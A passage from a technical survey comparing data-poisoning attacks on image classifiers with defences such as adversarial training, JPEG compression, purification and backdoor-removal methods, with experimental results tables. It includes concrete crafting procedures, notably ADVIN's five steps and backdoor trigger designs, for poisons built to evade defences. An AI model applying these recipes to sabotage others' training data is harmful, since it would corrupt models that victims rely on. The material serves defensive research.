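Adversarial training on clean data would give the same classifier, because the attack could reverse the weak features there too. So in this model the poison doesn't reduce the robust classifier's accuracy, and the whole drop from 97.7% to 84.1% comes from adversarial training.

The poisoner could also exaggerate the weak features, raising their means from 0.01y to 0.03y. An ordinary classifier then gives them too much weight, but its accuracy on clean data falls only to 97.1%. The defender's attack pulls the means back to 0.01y, which almost exactly restores the original weights and brings accuracy back to 97.7%.

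### Six poisons on CIFAR-10

Real networks behaved much as the model suggests. Tao and colleagues tested six poisons with an L∞ budget of 8/255:

- **L2C**, an earlier attack by Feng and colleagues, trains a second network to generate the changes. Making the poison took about five days.
- **P1** moves each image towards a fixed wrong class with 100 gradient steps, much like Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted poison.
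- **P2** moves each image further into its correct class, a simpler relative of error-minimising noise.
- **P3** resembles P1 but adds one shared pattern to all images of a class.
- **P4** resembles P2 but also uses one shared pattern per class.
- **P5** adds a random pattern to each class, which takes a few seconds to make.

They trained ResNet-18 networks on each set and measured their accuracy on clean test images:

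| Poison | Standard training | Training with random noise | PGD adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.62% | 94.26% | 85.18% |
| L2C | 15.76% | 17.10% | 82.84% |
| P1 | 15.70% | 17.32% | 84.18% |
| P2 | 61.35% | 63.36% | 86.74% |
| P3 | 9.40% | 10.52% | 86.37% |
| P4 | 13.58% | 14.37% | 83.18% |
| P5 | 10.12% | 27.56% | 84.57% |

Adversarial training brought accuracy back to between 83% and 87% in every case. Random noise barely helped except against P5. As in the Gaussian model, pushing images towards a wrong class (P1) did more harm than exaggerating the right one (P2). Most of the remaining loss came from the defence itself, since adversarial training on clean data reached 85.18%, within 2.4 points of all six results. The results for P2 and P3 were slightly above 85.18%, but the figures come from single runs, so they don't show that poison improves a model.

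P5 is surprising because its patterns are meaningless and every picture keeps its natural content. The network apparently relied almost entirely on the patterns, since they were the easiest way to tell the classes apart. The effect depends on the architecture, as a similar P5 poison, made with an L2 budget, failed against a DenseNet-121.

Other forms of adversarial training also worked. One, FAT, makes the attack harder as training proceeds, and it reached 84.22% to 88.98% accuracy on the six poisons and 87.43% on clean data. Adversarial training also helped networks that learn to predict how far a picture has been rotated, a task that needs no human labels.

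### Choosing the budget

The theorem requires a defender's budget at least as large as the poisoner's, but a smaller one often works better in practice. In a second set of experiments, Tao and colleagues gave the poisoner an L2 budget of 0.5 and varied the defender's. The best defence budget was about 0.4 against P3 and P4, about 0.25 against P1 and P2, and about 0.1 against P5. Larger budgets reduced accuracy slightly, while budgets that were too small left the poison effective.

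Zhu and colleagues measured the same trade-off for newer poisons, with a poison budget of 8/255 in L∞. Their comparison includes neural tangent generalisation attacks (NTGA), game-theoretic unlearnable examples (GUE) and transferable unlearnable examples (TUE). The columns give the defender's budget, and the entries are accuracies on clean CIFAR-10 test images:

| Training data | No defence | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
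|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.45% | 91.95% | 89.77% | 87.54% | 85.10% |
| Error-minimising noise | 24.17% | 52.81% | 84.29% | 85.42% | 84.57% |
| Adversarial examples | 11.21% | 22.48% | 88.14% | 85.48% | 82.70% |
| NTGA | 23.11% | 87.87% | 88.36% | 86.27% | 84.22% |
| GUE | 12.04% | 17.66% | 71.21% | 86.54% | 84.37% |
| TUE | 11.25% | 91.70% | 89.29% | 86.07% | 84.10% |

A defender who matches the poisoner's budget gets within 2.4 points of adversarial training on clean data, whichever of these poisons is present. A defender who knew that the data contained TUE could use 2/255 instead and gain 7.6 points, but that budget would fail badly against GUE or adversarial examples. A defender with a trustworthy set of clean test images can train a model at each of several budgets and keep the one that performs best on those images.

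Huang and colleagues tested a poisoner with a larger budget than the defender by tripling their noise to 24/255 and keeping the defence at 8/255. Accuracy after adversarial training fell to 79%, a modest loss given that the theorem no longer applied. Noise of that size is also easier to see, which defeats the purpose of protecting photographs that people want to share.

The attack used in adversarial training must also search a region of the right shape. Tao and colleagues showed this with images that join a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, with 0 always above a car and 1 always above a truck. Ordinary networks learn only the digits. When the digits were randomised at test time, a VGG-16 scored 49.1%, about chance. Adversarial training with an L∞ budget of 0.3 over the whole image scored 51.6%. When they instead let the attack change the digit without limit but not the photograph,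 accuracy rose to 91.2%. They could do this because they knew where the misleading feature was, which a defender usually doesn't.

### The cost in accuracy and the alternatives

Fowl and colleagues accept that adversarial training works against their poison but argue that it is impractical for many victims, because it takes more computation and lowers accuracy even on clean data. They cite a ResNet-50 whose ImageNet accuracy was 76.13% with ordinary training and 47.91% with adversarial training. They expect poisoned data to reduce the accuracy of an adversarially trained model further, so pushing a victim to use this defence could itself be a partial success for the poisoner.

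The objection is fair, but 47.91% overstates how much accuracy current models lose. In Bunzel's comparison of adversarially trained ImageNet models, the mean loss was 8.5 points at a budget of 4/255. That budget would meet the theorem's condition for poison of the same size, and poison of that size reduced the accuracy of Fowl and colleagues' undefended ResNet-18 to 3.57%. A victim with no other source of data would be much better off with the defence than without it.

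Victims may have options that need less computation, however. Zhu and colleagues saved the poisoned CIFAR-10 images as heavily compressed JPEG files, which discards fine detail, and then trained normally. At a quality setting of 30, accuracy was 86.30% for error-minimising noise, 81.50% for NTGA, 88.06% for GUE and 86.38% for TUE. Adversarial training at 8/255 gave about 84% to 85% for all four. D-VAE, a defence designed for unlearnable examples, did better than both, with 89.21% to 91.49% on the same poisons. Neither JPEG compression nor D-VAE has a guarantee like Tao and colleagues', and a poisoner who expected compression could try to make changes that survive it.

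Adding clean data is simpler again. Fowl and colleagues mixed clean and poisoned CIFAR-10 images and used ordinary training:

| Clean share of the data | Clean images only | Clean and poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% |
| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% |

When 10% of the data was clean, ordinary training did slightly better than the 83.01% accuracy that adversarial training achieved on fully poisoned data. When half the data was clean, it did about nine points better. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern with error-minimising noise: accuracy was 86.85% with 80% of the images poisoned and 94.38% with 20% poisoned. The poisoned images in these mixtures contribute almost nothing to training but do little harm.

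Adversarial training therefore makes sense against these poisons mainly when the poisoner controls nearly all the data, or nearly all the images of an important class. The bird and face experiments show that a model can fail on one class even when the rest of the training set is clean. A victim who measures only average accuracy could miss this, since failing on one of ten equally common classes lowers the average by at most ten percentage points.

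## Poisons designed to withstand adversarial training

Adversarial training recovers most of the accuracy lost to ordinary availability poisons because the defender's attack can undo the poisoner's changes. Since 2021, researchers have designed poisons for victims who use this defence. Some make changes too large for the defender's attack to undo, and some alter the robust features that an adversarially trained network relies on. Others leave clean accuracy intact but make the trained network easier to fool at test time.

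*Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2021) introduced ADVIN, which combines a large budget with robust features. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues) adapted error-minimising noise to a defender with a small budget. Two later studies gave the poisoner and the defender equal budgets. The first, *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022), attacked test-time robustness. Five of its six authors had also worked on the risk bound described in the previous section. The second, *Is Adversarial Training Really a Silver Bullet for Mitigating Data Poisoning?* (Wen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), lowered clean accuracy.

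These are their main CIFAR-10 results. Each arrow shows the change from adversarial training on clean data to adversarial training on poisoned data. A dash means the study's main result covers only clean accuracy.

| Budgets | Study | Poison | Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poison larger | Wang and colleagues | 32/255 | 8/255 | 85.14% → 56.52% | 51.71% → 0.57% (PGD) |
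| Poison larger | *Robust Unlearnable Examples* | 8/255 | 4/255 | 89.51% → 48.16% | – |
| Equal | Tao and colleagues | 8/255 | 8/255 | 82.17% → 88.07% | 46.99% → 35.44% (AutoAttack) |
| Equal | Wen and colleagues | 8/255 | 8/255 | 13.31 points lower | – |

### ADVIN: robust features of the wrong class

Fowl and colleagues made their poison using an ordinary network, whose features are mostly non-robust. Wang and colleagues compared this kind of poison with poison made using an adversarially trained network, both with a perturbation budget of 32/255. The poison from the ordinary network had almost no effect on an adversarially trained victim model. The poison from the adversarially trained network lowered the victim's accuracy under attack from about 50% to about 30%.

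The choice of target class also mattered. Pushing each image towards a random class, its least likely class or its most easily confused class had little effect. Accuracy under attack fell to between 30% and 35% only when the poison pushed all images of a class towards the same wrong class, with a different target for each class. The victim can then learn a consistent false rule, such as "robust cat features mean dog".

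A pre-trained crafting network still differs from the victim, which starts from random weights and sees only poisoned images. ADVIN therefore trains a new source network while it makes the poison:

1. Start with a random change to each image.
2. Use 60 steps of PGD to push each image towards the target for its class.
3. Adversarially train the source network on the altered images for 30 steps, with the target classes as labels.
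4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the source network assigns 99% of the altered images to their targets.
5. Release the images with their original, correct labels.

The procedure usually finished in less than one epoch. It reduced the victim's accuracy under attack to 0.6%, compared with 31.4% when the poison came from the pre-trained network. Robust features don't explain all of the harm. When Wang and colleagues used ordinary training in step 3, the poison still lowered clean accuracy by about 16 points and accuracy under attack by about 46.

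A budget of 32/255 allows each pixel to change by up to about an eighth of the brightness range. Wang and colleagues argue that the pictures remain recognisable, but changes of this size are harder to hide than those within the usual 8/255.

### Robust error-minimising noise

Fu and colleagues made error-minimising noise that keeps an image's loss low even after a simulated attack by the defender. For each image, they solve

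minimise over u the maximum over a of J(θ, x + u + a, y)

where u is the poison, limited to ρᵤ, and a is the simulated attack, limited to ρₐ. They also train the source network θ to lower the same loss, so the whole problem has three levels.

The poison's budget ρᵤ must be larger than the simulated attack's budget ρₐ. Otherwise, the simulated attack can use a = −u to restore the original image. The maximum loss is then at least the loss on the original, whatever u the poisoner chooses. This is the risk bound applied to a single image.

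With a poison budget of 8/255 and a simulated attack of 4/255, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Defender's budget | Clean data | Error-minimising noise | Robust error-minimising noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 94.66% | 13.20% | 27.09% |
| 1/255 | 93.74% | 22.08% | 28.21% |
| 2/255 | 92.37% | 71.43% | 30.69% |
| 3/255 | 90.90% | 87.71% | 35.80% |
| 4/255 | 89.51% | 88.62% | 48.16% |

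The new noise is weaker than the old against ordinary training but far stronger once the defender's budget reaches 2/255. Zhu and colleagues later tested it against larger defence budgets. Models trained on the poisoned data reached 81.91% accuracy at 6/255 and 85.99% at 8/255, compared with 87.54% and 85.10% for models trained on clean data. The noise therefore no longer reduced clean accuracy when the defender's budget matched the poisoner's.

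The noise also has to remain effective after the random crops and flips that victims commonly use in training, so Fu and colleagues averaged over such transformations when generating it. Without this averaging, a victim with a budget of 4/255 reached 89.41% accuracy, almost the same as when trained on clean data. The poison also failed against one architecture, DenseNet-121, which reached 81.48% when trained on poisoned data and 83.27% when trained on clean data.

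### Poison that raises clean accuracy

Tao and colleagues' "stability attack" makes "hypocritical" changes, which push each image further into its correct class. These changes strengthen non-robust features so much that the defender's adversarial perturbations can no longer cancel them.

In the Gaussian model from the previous section, adversarial training only cancelled the poisoner's exaggeration of the weak features. The means of these features returned to 0.01y, so the classifier kept using them and was 97.7% accurate on clean data. But at test time, an attacker with a budget of 0.02 can shift those means to −0.01y, which lowers accuracy to about 16%. Adversarial training on clean data would have produced a classifier that uses only the strong feature and is about 84% accurate under the same attack.

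Tao and colleagues crafted the poison for real images with a slightly robust network, which they had adversarially trained for ten epochs with a budget of 2/255. In the main experiment, clean accuracy rose by 5.9 points while accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 11.6. A victim who checked only clean accuracy would think the poisoned data had improved the model. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, clean accuracy also rose, from 93.95% to 96.06%, while accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 50.50% to 35.43%.

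Earlier poisons had much less effect on robustness at these budgets. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 47.25% with Huang and colleagues' unlearnable examples and 46.13% with Fowl and colleagues' poison. Robust error-minimising noise was an exception, reducing it to 33.09% even though the noise no longer harms clean accuracy when the budgets match. That noise took over 22 hours to make, compared with 36 minutes for the hypocritical changes.

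### Entangled features

Wen and colleagues lowered clean accuracy without a larger budget by making the classes harder to separate. Their method, EntF, works on a network's internal features. In their published code, the poisoner trains a reference network, computes the average features of each class and then alters the images. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (2025) describes two versions. EntF-push moves images away from the average of their own class, and EntF-pull moves them towards the average of the nearest other class.

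Suppose a robust feature averages 1 for dogs and −1 for parrots, and a change within the budget can shift it by 0.5. On clean data, the defender's attack brings the averages to 0.5 and −0.5, so the feature still separates the classes. If the poisoner has already moved them to 0.5 and −0.5, the defender's attack brings both to 0, and the network learns nothing from a feature that would have separated the classes on clean images. Tao and colleagues' proof that adversarial poison is harmless in the Gaussian model doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a budget of less than half the robust feature's mean.

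Wen and colleagues' poison lowered accuracy by 13.31 points, seven times as much as existing methods did at the same budgets. Discarding 83% of the training data would have had the same effect. Zhu and colleagues measured a smaller drop for EntF, from 85.10% to 75.72%. They also found that a network trained on the same poison without adversarial training reached 91.96%, so a victim who needs only clean accuracy could avoid most of the harm by training that way. Wen and colleagues anticipated this and showed that a hybrid poison can affect both kinds of training.

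### How the risk bound survives

None of the four results contradicts the theorem that a model's ordinary risk on clean data is no higher than its adversarial risk on poisoned data. The theorem requires the defender's perturbation budget to be at least as large as the poisoner's, and ADVIN and robust error-minimising noise break that condition. ADVIN's victim model classified over 95% of the poisoned training images correctly under attack, yet misclassified 43% of clean test images. If the condition had held, the model's error rate on the clean originals of the training images would also have been below 5%. But ADVIN can move an image by 32/255, and the defender trained only against perturbations of up to 8/255.

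EntF meets the condition on budgets, but it keeps the adversarial risk high. If a network misclassifies half of the poisoned images under attack, the theorem only bounds its error rate on clean images at 50%, which allows rates of 15%, 25% or 45%. Adversarial training lowers this bound, but the lowest achievable value may still be large if the poison has made the classes overlap.

The stability attack left clean accuracy high, as the theorem would allow, but raised the risk under a test-time attack, which the theorem doesn't cover. Tao and colleagues proved a second bound for that risk, and it requires a defence budget of 2ε. Suppose the poisoner and the test-time attacker can each change a pixel by up to 0.03. If the poisoner moves a pixel from 0.50 to 0.53 and the attacker moves the original to 0.47, the two altered pixels differ by 0.06. A defender who trains on the poisoned images against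 changes of 0.06 therefore covers every image that the test-time attacker could produce.

### Poisons from 2025 and 2026

Zhu and colleagues used their theory of mutual information to design a stronger poison, MI-UE. It makes a network's features nearly identical for all images of a class and dissimilar between classes. With a poison budget of 8/255, it reduced the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks on CIFAR-10 to 9.95%. Adversarially trained networks reached 31.79% at a defence budget of 4/255, 45.55% at 6/255 and 70.56% at 8/255. The last figure is 14.5 points below the accuracy of adversarial training on clean data, a larger drop than they measured for EntF. Unlike EntF, MI-UE also works against ordinary training.

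Other recent poisons are less effective against adversarial training than they appear from their headline figures. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimisation* reports 74.5% accuracy after adversarial training on its poisoned data, 21.5 points lower than after training on the original data. That implies a baseline of 96%, which is too high for typical adversarial training on CIFAR-10-like data, so adversarial training itself probably accounts for some of the difference.

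*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) makes its poison with only linear classifiers. Adversarial training at 8/255 gave 79.25% accuracy with the poisoned data and 80.59% with clean data. The paper argues that forcing the victim to spend compute on adversarial training is still a practical victory, because the poison takes little compute to make. It concedes that there will always be ways to learn from images that keep their visual content.

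*Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports that accuracy is often close to random guessing under both augmentation and adversarial training. If the poison's changes to the images fall within the defender's budget, the risk bound implies that the victim's model must also misclassify most attacked training images. The victim would notice this during training, whereas ADVIN's victim sees almost perfect training accuracy.

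### Raising the defence budget

Tao and colleagues found that a defence budget below the 16/255 their theorem requires worked well against the stability attack. Raising the budget from 8/255 to 14/255 increased accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.44% to 48.63%, slightly more than training on clean data with a budget of 8/255 achieves. Clean accuracy fell from 88.07% to 80.00%. Adding augmentation while keeping the budget at 8/255 helped less. The best of four methods, Gaussian blur, reached 40.07% under AutoAttack.

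Raising the defence budget is a poor way to counter ADVIN, because a large budget lowers accuracy even when the training data is clean. At a budget of 16/255, clean accuracy was 67.36% after training on poisoned data and 67.94% after training on clean data, so the poison barely reduced it. At 32/255, which matches the poison's budget, the figures were 32.53% and 34.50%. Meeting the theorem's condition would therefore roughly halve the clean accuracy available at 16/255.

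A stability attack could mislead a defender who chooses the budget by clean accuracy alone, since the most vulnerable model may have the highest clean accuracy. The defender also needs to measure accuracy under attack.

### Augmentation, compression and purification

Preprocessing often works better than adversarial training against the newer poisons when the defender needs only clean accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tested several methods on CIFAR-10:

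| Defence | Clean data | Robust error-minimising noise | MI-UE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45% | 22.94% | 9.95% |
| Adversarial training, 8/255 | 85.10% | 85.99% | 70.56% |
| Mixup | 95.83% | 18.74% | 10.78% |
| UEraser | 93.28% | 69.63% | 67.14% |
| Orthogonal projection | 88.82% | 29.61% | 19.29% |
| JPEG compression, quality 30 | 88.17% | 85.24% | 84.99% |
| D-VAE | 93.29% | 86.38% | 84.86% |
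| AVATAR | 89.15% | 86.28% | 86.18% |

UEraser applies several strong random transformations to each image and trains on the version with the highest loss. This resembles adversarial training, but the changes don't have to stay within a small norm. UEraser helped far more than ordinary augmentation such as Mixup. Orthogonal projection removes the patterns that are most predictive for a linear classifier, but it didn't work well against either poison. D-VAE reconstructs the images with an autoencoder, while AVATAR adds noise to them and then removes it with a diffusion model, a kind of image generator.

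Compressing or reconstructing the training data can remove the poisoner's pattern even if the defender doesn't know the perturbation budget. These methods do not make the trained network robust to adversarial examples, so they can't replace adversarial training for a defender who needs both kinds of protection. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* reports that its poison resists D-VAE and orthogonal projection as well as adversarial training.

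*A Gradient based Adversarial Augmentation Framework for Mitigating Unlearnable Datasets* (2026) proposes another defence based on augmentation, and cites APBench, a 2024 benchmark for availability poisons and defences. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026), a survey, lists ARMOR, a poison meant to protect unlearnable examples against augmentation.

A victim can also start from a network trained on other data. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) reports that existing unlearnable examples lose their effect on pretrained models. To overcome this, it proposes a poison that pushes images towards a series of wrong classes.

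Adding clean data weakens these poisons too. When 20% of the images were clean, adversarial training at 4/255 reached 88.09% accuracy on robust error-minimising noise, up from 48.16% with no clean images. Against ADVIN, the same share raised clean accuracy from 56.52% to 80.57% and accuracy under PGD from 0.57% to 37.92%. Clean data weakened the stability attack less. Accuracy under PGD was 37.61% on fully poisoned data, 43.66% with 20% clean data and 50.63% on fully clean data.

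## Backdoors: when adversarial training helps and when it harms

Adversarial training has cut the attack success rate of some backdoors from nearly 100% to under 5%, but has raised that of another from under 5% to 65%. The result seems to depend mostly on how much of the trigger the adversarial perturbations used in training can imitate or erase.

### Why a small patch escapes the guarantee

Like the 4×4 sticker described earlier, a 3×3 patch changes few pixels, but each by a large amount. A black-and-white checkerboard on the mid-grey corner of a CIFAR-10 picture shifts every colour value in the patch by 0.5, about 16 times the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. The change has an L2 size of about 2.6, five times a typical budget of 0.5. A network that resists every change within either budget may still respond to the patch.

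The risk bound that covers availability poisoning limits errors on clean images, which a backdoored model classifies correctly anyway. It sets no limit on errors when the trigger is present, so it wouldn't protect against backdoors even with a larger budget.

Attackers can use such large changes because the picture only has to stay recognisable to people. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) contrast this with adversarial examples, whose changes are usually meant to be invisible. In one of their ImageNet examples, the backdoor trigger covers 4.6% of the picture. They conclude that making a model resist small changes does little to remove backdoors.

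Standard adversarial training may also rarely produce perturbations that resemble the trigger. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), untargeted PGD attacks on backdoored networks caused many errors, but these did not favour the backdoor's class because the region that activates the backdoor is not near most images. If the training examples also miss that region, nothing in training contradicts the planted rule.

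### Clean-label patches

The main evidence of harm comes from Weng and colleagues, who added a patch to the bottom-right corner of 5% of the training images. The patch was 3×3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 21×21 on ImageNet. All the poisoned images came from the target class and kept their correct labels. They chose a weak attack because stronger clean-label attacks use a second network to make the trigger easier to learn, and they wanted to avoid interfering with adversarial training.

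They then trained networks with and without adversarial examples. The PGD attack took 10 steps with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 5 steps with a budget of 8/255 on the other two datasets. In a supplementary test, Weng and colleagues replaced PGD with FGSM, using the targeted version to prevent label leaking. These are the backdoor's success rates:

| Data | Ordinary training | FGSM training | PGD training |
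|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% | 44.7% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 83.7% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 18.8% | 65.4% |

Training on FGSM examples made the backdoor more reliable on all three datasets, by 15 to 28 percentage points, compared with 36 to 62 points for PGD. FGSM training also reduced clean accuracy less than PGD training did. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 90% with ordinary training, 84.9% with FGSM and 79.3% with PGD.

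The increase is likely smaller because FGSM is a weaker attack, so training on it has less effect on what the network learns. The experiment can't confirm this, because Weng and colleagues tested the FGSM-trained networks' robustness only against FGSM. A network that had lost its resistance to PGD through catastrophic overfitting would still have scored well on that test.

No one appears to have published a test of training on BIM or Carlini-Wagner examples when the data contains a backdoor. The PGD results are a reasonable guide to BIM, which differs from PGD only in its starting point. They are a weaker guide to the Carlini-Wagner attack, whose perturbations may be much smaller than the budget allows.

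The poisoning rate in the main experiment was very high. One class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so 5% of the dataset is half of the target class. (A single ImageNet class holds only about 0.1% of the images, so the rate there can't literally have been 5%. In a reply to reviewers at NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, the authors equate half of an ImageNet class with 0.05% of the data.) But Weng and colleagues also tried fewer poisoned images and less conspicuous triggers. Each arrow below runs from ordinary to PGD training:

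| Variation | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth as many poisoned images | 15.2% → 88.9% | 0.6% → 20.8% |
| Smallest patch (1×1 or 7×7) | 31.1% → 69.8% | 3.7% → 18.2% |
| Patch in a random corner | 31.4% → 95.1% | 3.4% → 63.5% |
| Watermark instead of a patch | 84.2% → 90.9% | 13.4% → 46.8% |
| Blue channel set to zero in the patch area | 33.5% → 72.4% | 1.1% → 16.4% |

The success rate rose every time. It also rose when the defender trained with an L2 budget or used a network with twice as many filters per layer. Interval bound propagation, which trains on guaranteed limits for the network's outputs instead of on attacks, had the same effect. With 0.5% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, it raised the success rate from 81.8% to 100%.

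### Robust features and the reviewers' objections

Weng and colleagues attribute the harm to robust features, which an adversarially trained network relies on more. A bright patch is one such feature. If poisoned images have a white corner pixel and other images have a black one, an attack with a budget of 8/255 can only darken the white pixel from 1 to 0.97 or brighten the black one from 0 to 0.03. The network can still easily tell the two pixels apart, and the patch always appears with the same label.

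The paper supports this with saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most influence a prediction. For an ImageNet picture with and without the trigger, the adversarially trained network's maps followed shapes that people would recognise.

One reviewer of Weng and colleagues' paper found the effect interesting but called the explanation weak because it rested on a single example image. Another agreed that the effect was real but said its source needed more study. The meta-review suggested the narrower claim that robust models use different features from ordinary ones, and so more readily pick up triggers that are consistent with the class.

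The narrower claim fits the data better than a general trade-off between two kinds of robustness. Adding denoising layers to a CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training raised the backdoor's success rate from 64.1% to 99.6% without improving accuracy under PGD, which stayed at 0%. On MNIST, the same layers lowered the success rate from 17.2% to 9.6%.

Another result came from the authors' reply to the reviewers. They penalised large input gradients during training on CIFAR-10, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes:

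| Strength of the penalty | Accuracy under attack | Backdoor success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 45.3% |
| 0.005 | 0.7% | 80.2% |
| 0.01 | 2.5% | 88.9% |
| 0.035 | 13.2% | 99.3% |

The backdoor became much more effective long before the network was usefully robust. Its success rate therefore doesn't rise in proportion to robustness, though a slight shift towards robust features could be enough to make the network respond to the patch.

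The result for the blue-channel trigger is what the robust-feature explanation would predict, although Weng and colleagues thought the trigger was an exception because people barely notice it and it seems to be a non-robust feature. Setting a blue value of 0.5 to zero changes it by 0.5, far more than the defender's attack limit of 8/255, so the attack can't undo the change.

### Finding the poison and removing the trigger

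Some defences look for poisoned images before the final training run. The spectral signatures method trains a first network on all the data, then removes the images whose internal representations are most unusual for their class. Activation clustering divides the representations of each class into two groups and removes the suspicious one. Weng and colleagues found that both methods worked badly when the network was adversarially trained and the poison was clean-label.

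They measured the share of removed images that were poisoned. With spectral signatures on CIFAR-10, it was 50.1%, 10.6% and 5.2% when 5%, 1% and 0.5% of the dataset was poisoned. The poisoned images made up 50%, 10% and 5% of the target class, so removing images from that class at random would have worked about as well. With 5% of the dataset poisoned, the backdoor still succeeded 97.1% of the time after the removal.

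The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because Weng and colleagues used a dirty-label attack on the ordinary networks. In this kind of attack, the poisoned images don't match their labels, which should make them easier to find. Spectral signatures found them with 81.6% precision on CIFAR-10 and 100% on ImageNet. Some of the difference in detection between ordinary and adversarially trained networks may come from the labels.

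On ImageNet, activation clustering lowered the attack's success rate from 65.4% to 11.9%, but only by making the network less likely to give the attacker's label to any image. It had removed so many clean images of the target class that the network recognised only 8% of that class at test time, down from 38%.

Adversarial training helped Neural Cleanse, a defence applied after training. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change to images that makes a trained network give every class the same label, treats that change as a possible trigger, and retrains the network to ignore it. It works poorly against complicated triggers in ordinary networks. With a complex watermark on CIFAR-10, it reduced the attack's success rate from 99.7% to 39.3% in an ordinary network trained on dirty-label poison, and from 92.7% to 1.2% in an adversarially trained network with clean-label poison. On ImageNet, with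 the same difference in poison type, the corresponding rates after the repair were 39.8% and 4.0%. Weng and colleagues suggest combining adversarial training with Neural Cleanse as a quick way to get robustness to both adversarial examples and backdoors.

### Budget and trigger shape

Gao and colleagues argued that Weng and colleagues' findings were incomplete because Weng's team had tested too few kinds of adversarial training. Gao's team used ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and varied both the budget of the defender's attack and the kind of change it could make.

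For a clean-label 3×3 patch in 0.5% of the images, the backdoor's success rate rose with the L∞ budget of adversarial training, reaching 100% at about 12/255, then fell to nearly zero at 16/255. The larger budget also reduced clean accuracy, from about 80% at 12/255 to about 70% at 16/255.

This conflicts with Weng and colleagues' reply to their reviewers, which reports a success rate of 99.3% to 100% at every budget from 4/255 to 16/255. The poisoning rate may explain the difference. Poisoning 5% of the dataset put the patch on half of the target class, while poisoning 0.5% put it on only one in twenty of that class's images. A network that cannot easily fit its training images under a strong attack might still learn a common pattern but fail to learn a rare one. This is a guess, because neither group varied both the budget and the poisoning rate.

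In a separate comparison, Gao and colleagues report a 100% success rate for the 3×3 patch with ordinary training. If the settings were the same, L∞ training can't have made the backdoor more effective than it was with no defence, and the success rate was returning to 100% from a lower rate as the budget increased.

L∞ training worked much better against triggers that cover the whole image. A blended trigger mixes a second picture faintly into the first:

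x′ = (1 − α)x + αt

Here t is the trigger picture, a Hello Kitty cartoon, and α sets how visible it is. Gao and colleagues poisoned 5% of the data this way and changed the labels to the target class. Adversarial training with a budget of 4/255 cut the attack's success rate from 98.47% to 4.56%, but clean accuracy also fell, from 94.50% to 87.17%.

Random noise was a poor substitute. When Gao and colleagues added enough Gaussian noise to give about the same clean accuracy, 86.92%, the backdoor still succeeded 56.86% of the time. More noise reduced that rate to 12.53% but also lowered clean accuracy to 79.38%.

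Results for other whole-image triggers varied. In the 2023 journal version of their paper, Gao and colleagues added tests of a trigger made of faint sinusoidal stripes. L∞ training stopped it only at a budget of about 12/255, where clean accuracy was near 78%. Almost any kind of adversarial training easily stopped WaNet, which bends the image slightly instead of adding a pattern.

### Spatial adversarial training

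Spatial adversarial training uses an attack that moves pixels instead of changing their values. For each training image, the attack searches for a distortion that raises the loss, within a budget that limits how far pixels can move.

Such an attack can damage a patch that an L∞ attack barely affects. If the patch is a checkerboard with squares one pixel wide, a one-pixel shift swaps black and white, and a half-pixel shift averages each black pixel with a white neighbour, which turns the pattern grey. A dog shifted by half a pixel is still recognisable. Gao and colleagues suggest that such distortions break up the trigger, so the network never receives it in a stable form.

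With a spatial budget of 0.025, the success rate of the 3×3 patch fell from 100% to 3.03%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.82% to 84.21%. Random distortions that gave a similar clean accuracy left the success rate at 44.98%.

Ordinary data augmentation also moves pixels around, but an attacker can plan for it. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reports that standard augmentation made a trigger in one corner almost useless, but a trigger in all four corners worked better with augmentation than without. Gao and colleagues used the four-corner trigger in one of their tests, and spatial adversarial training stopped it.

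The method left the blended trigger with a success rate of about 80%, because a slightly distorted cartoon spread over the whole picture is still recognisable. Dirty-label patches were harder to stop than clean-label ones. In the journal version, stopping the dirty-label ones took a spatial budget of about 0.075, and even this failed when the attacker had poisoned 10% of the data.

### Composite adversarial training

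A defender usually doesn't know what the trigger looks like, so Gao and colleagues combined the spatial and L∞ attacks in composite adversarial training. For each batch, the defender distorts the images with the spatial attack, then adds an L∞ perturbation to them and trains on the result.

They tested it on seven dirty-label and clean-label backdoors in CIFAR-10, with a spatial budget of 0.025 and an L∞ budget of 2/255. The patch triggers were in 1% of the images and the whole-image triggers in 5%. For comparison, they ran four other defences:

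- Fine-pruning removes neurons from the trained network.
- Neural attention distillation retrains the network with the help of a second one.
- DPSGD clips the training gradients and adds noise to them.
- Anti-backdoor learning picks out suspicious images early in training and later makes the network unlearn them.

| Defence | Mean clean accuracy | Mean success rate | Highest success rate | Needs clean data |
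|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.41% | 97.24% | 100% | – |
| Fine-pruning | 92.17% | 79.00% | 99.92% | Yes |
| Neural attention distillation | 88.20% | 7.77% | 18.62% | Yes |
| DPSGD | 70.74% | 75.51% | 99.92% | No |
| Anti-backdoor learning | 80.48% | 61.16% | 98.83% | No |
| Composite adversarial training | 81.60% | 2.44% | 5.48% | No |

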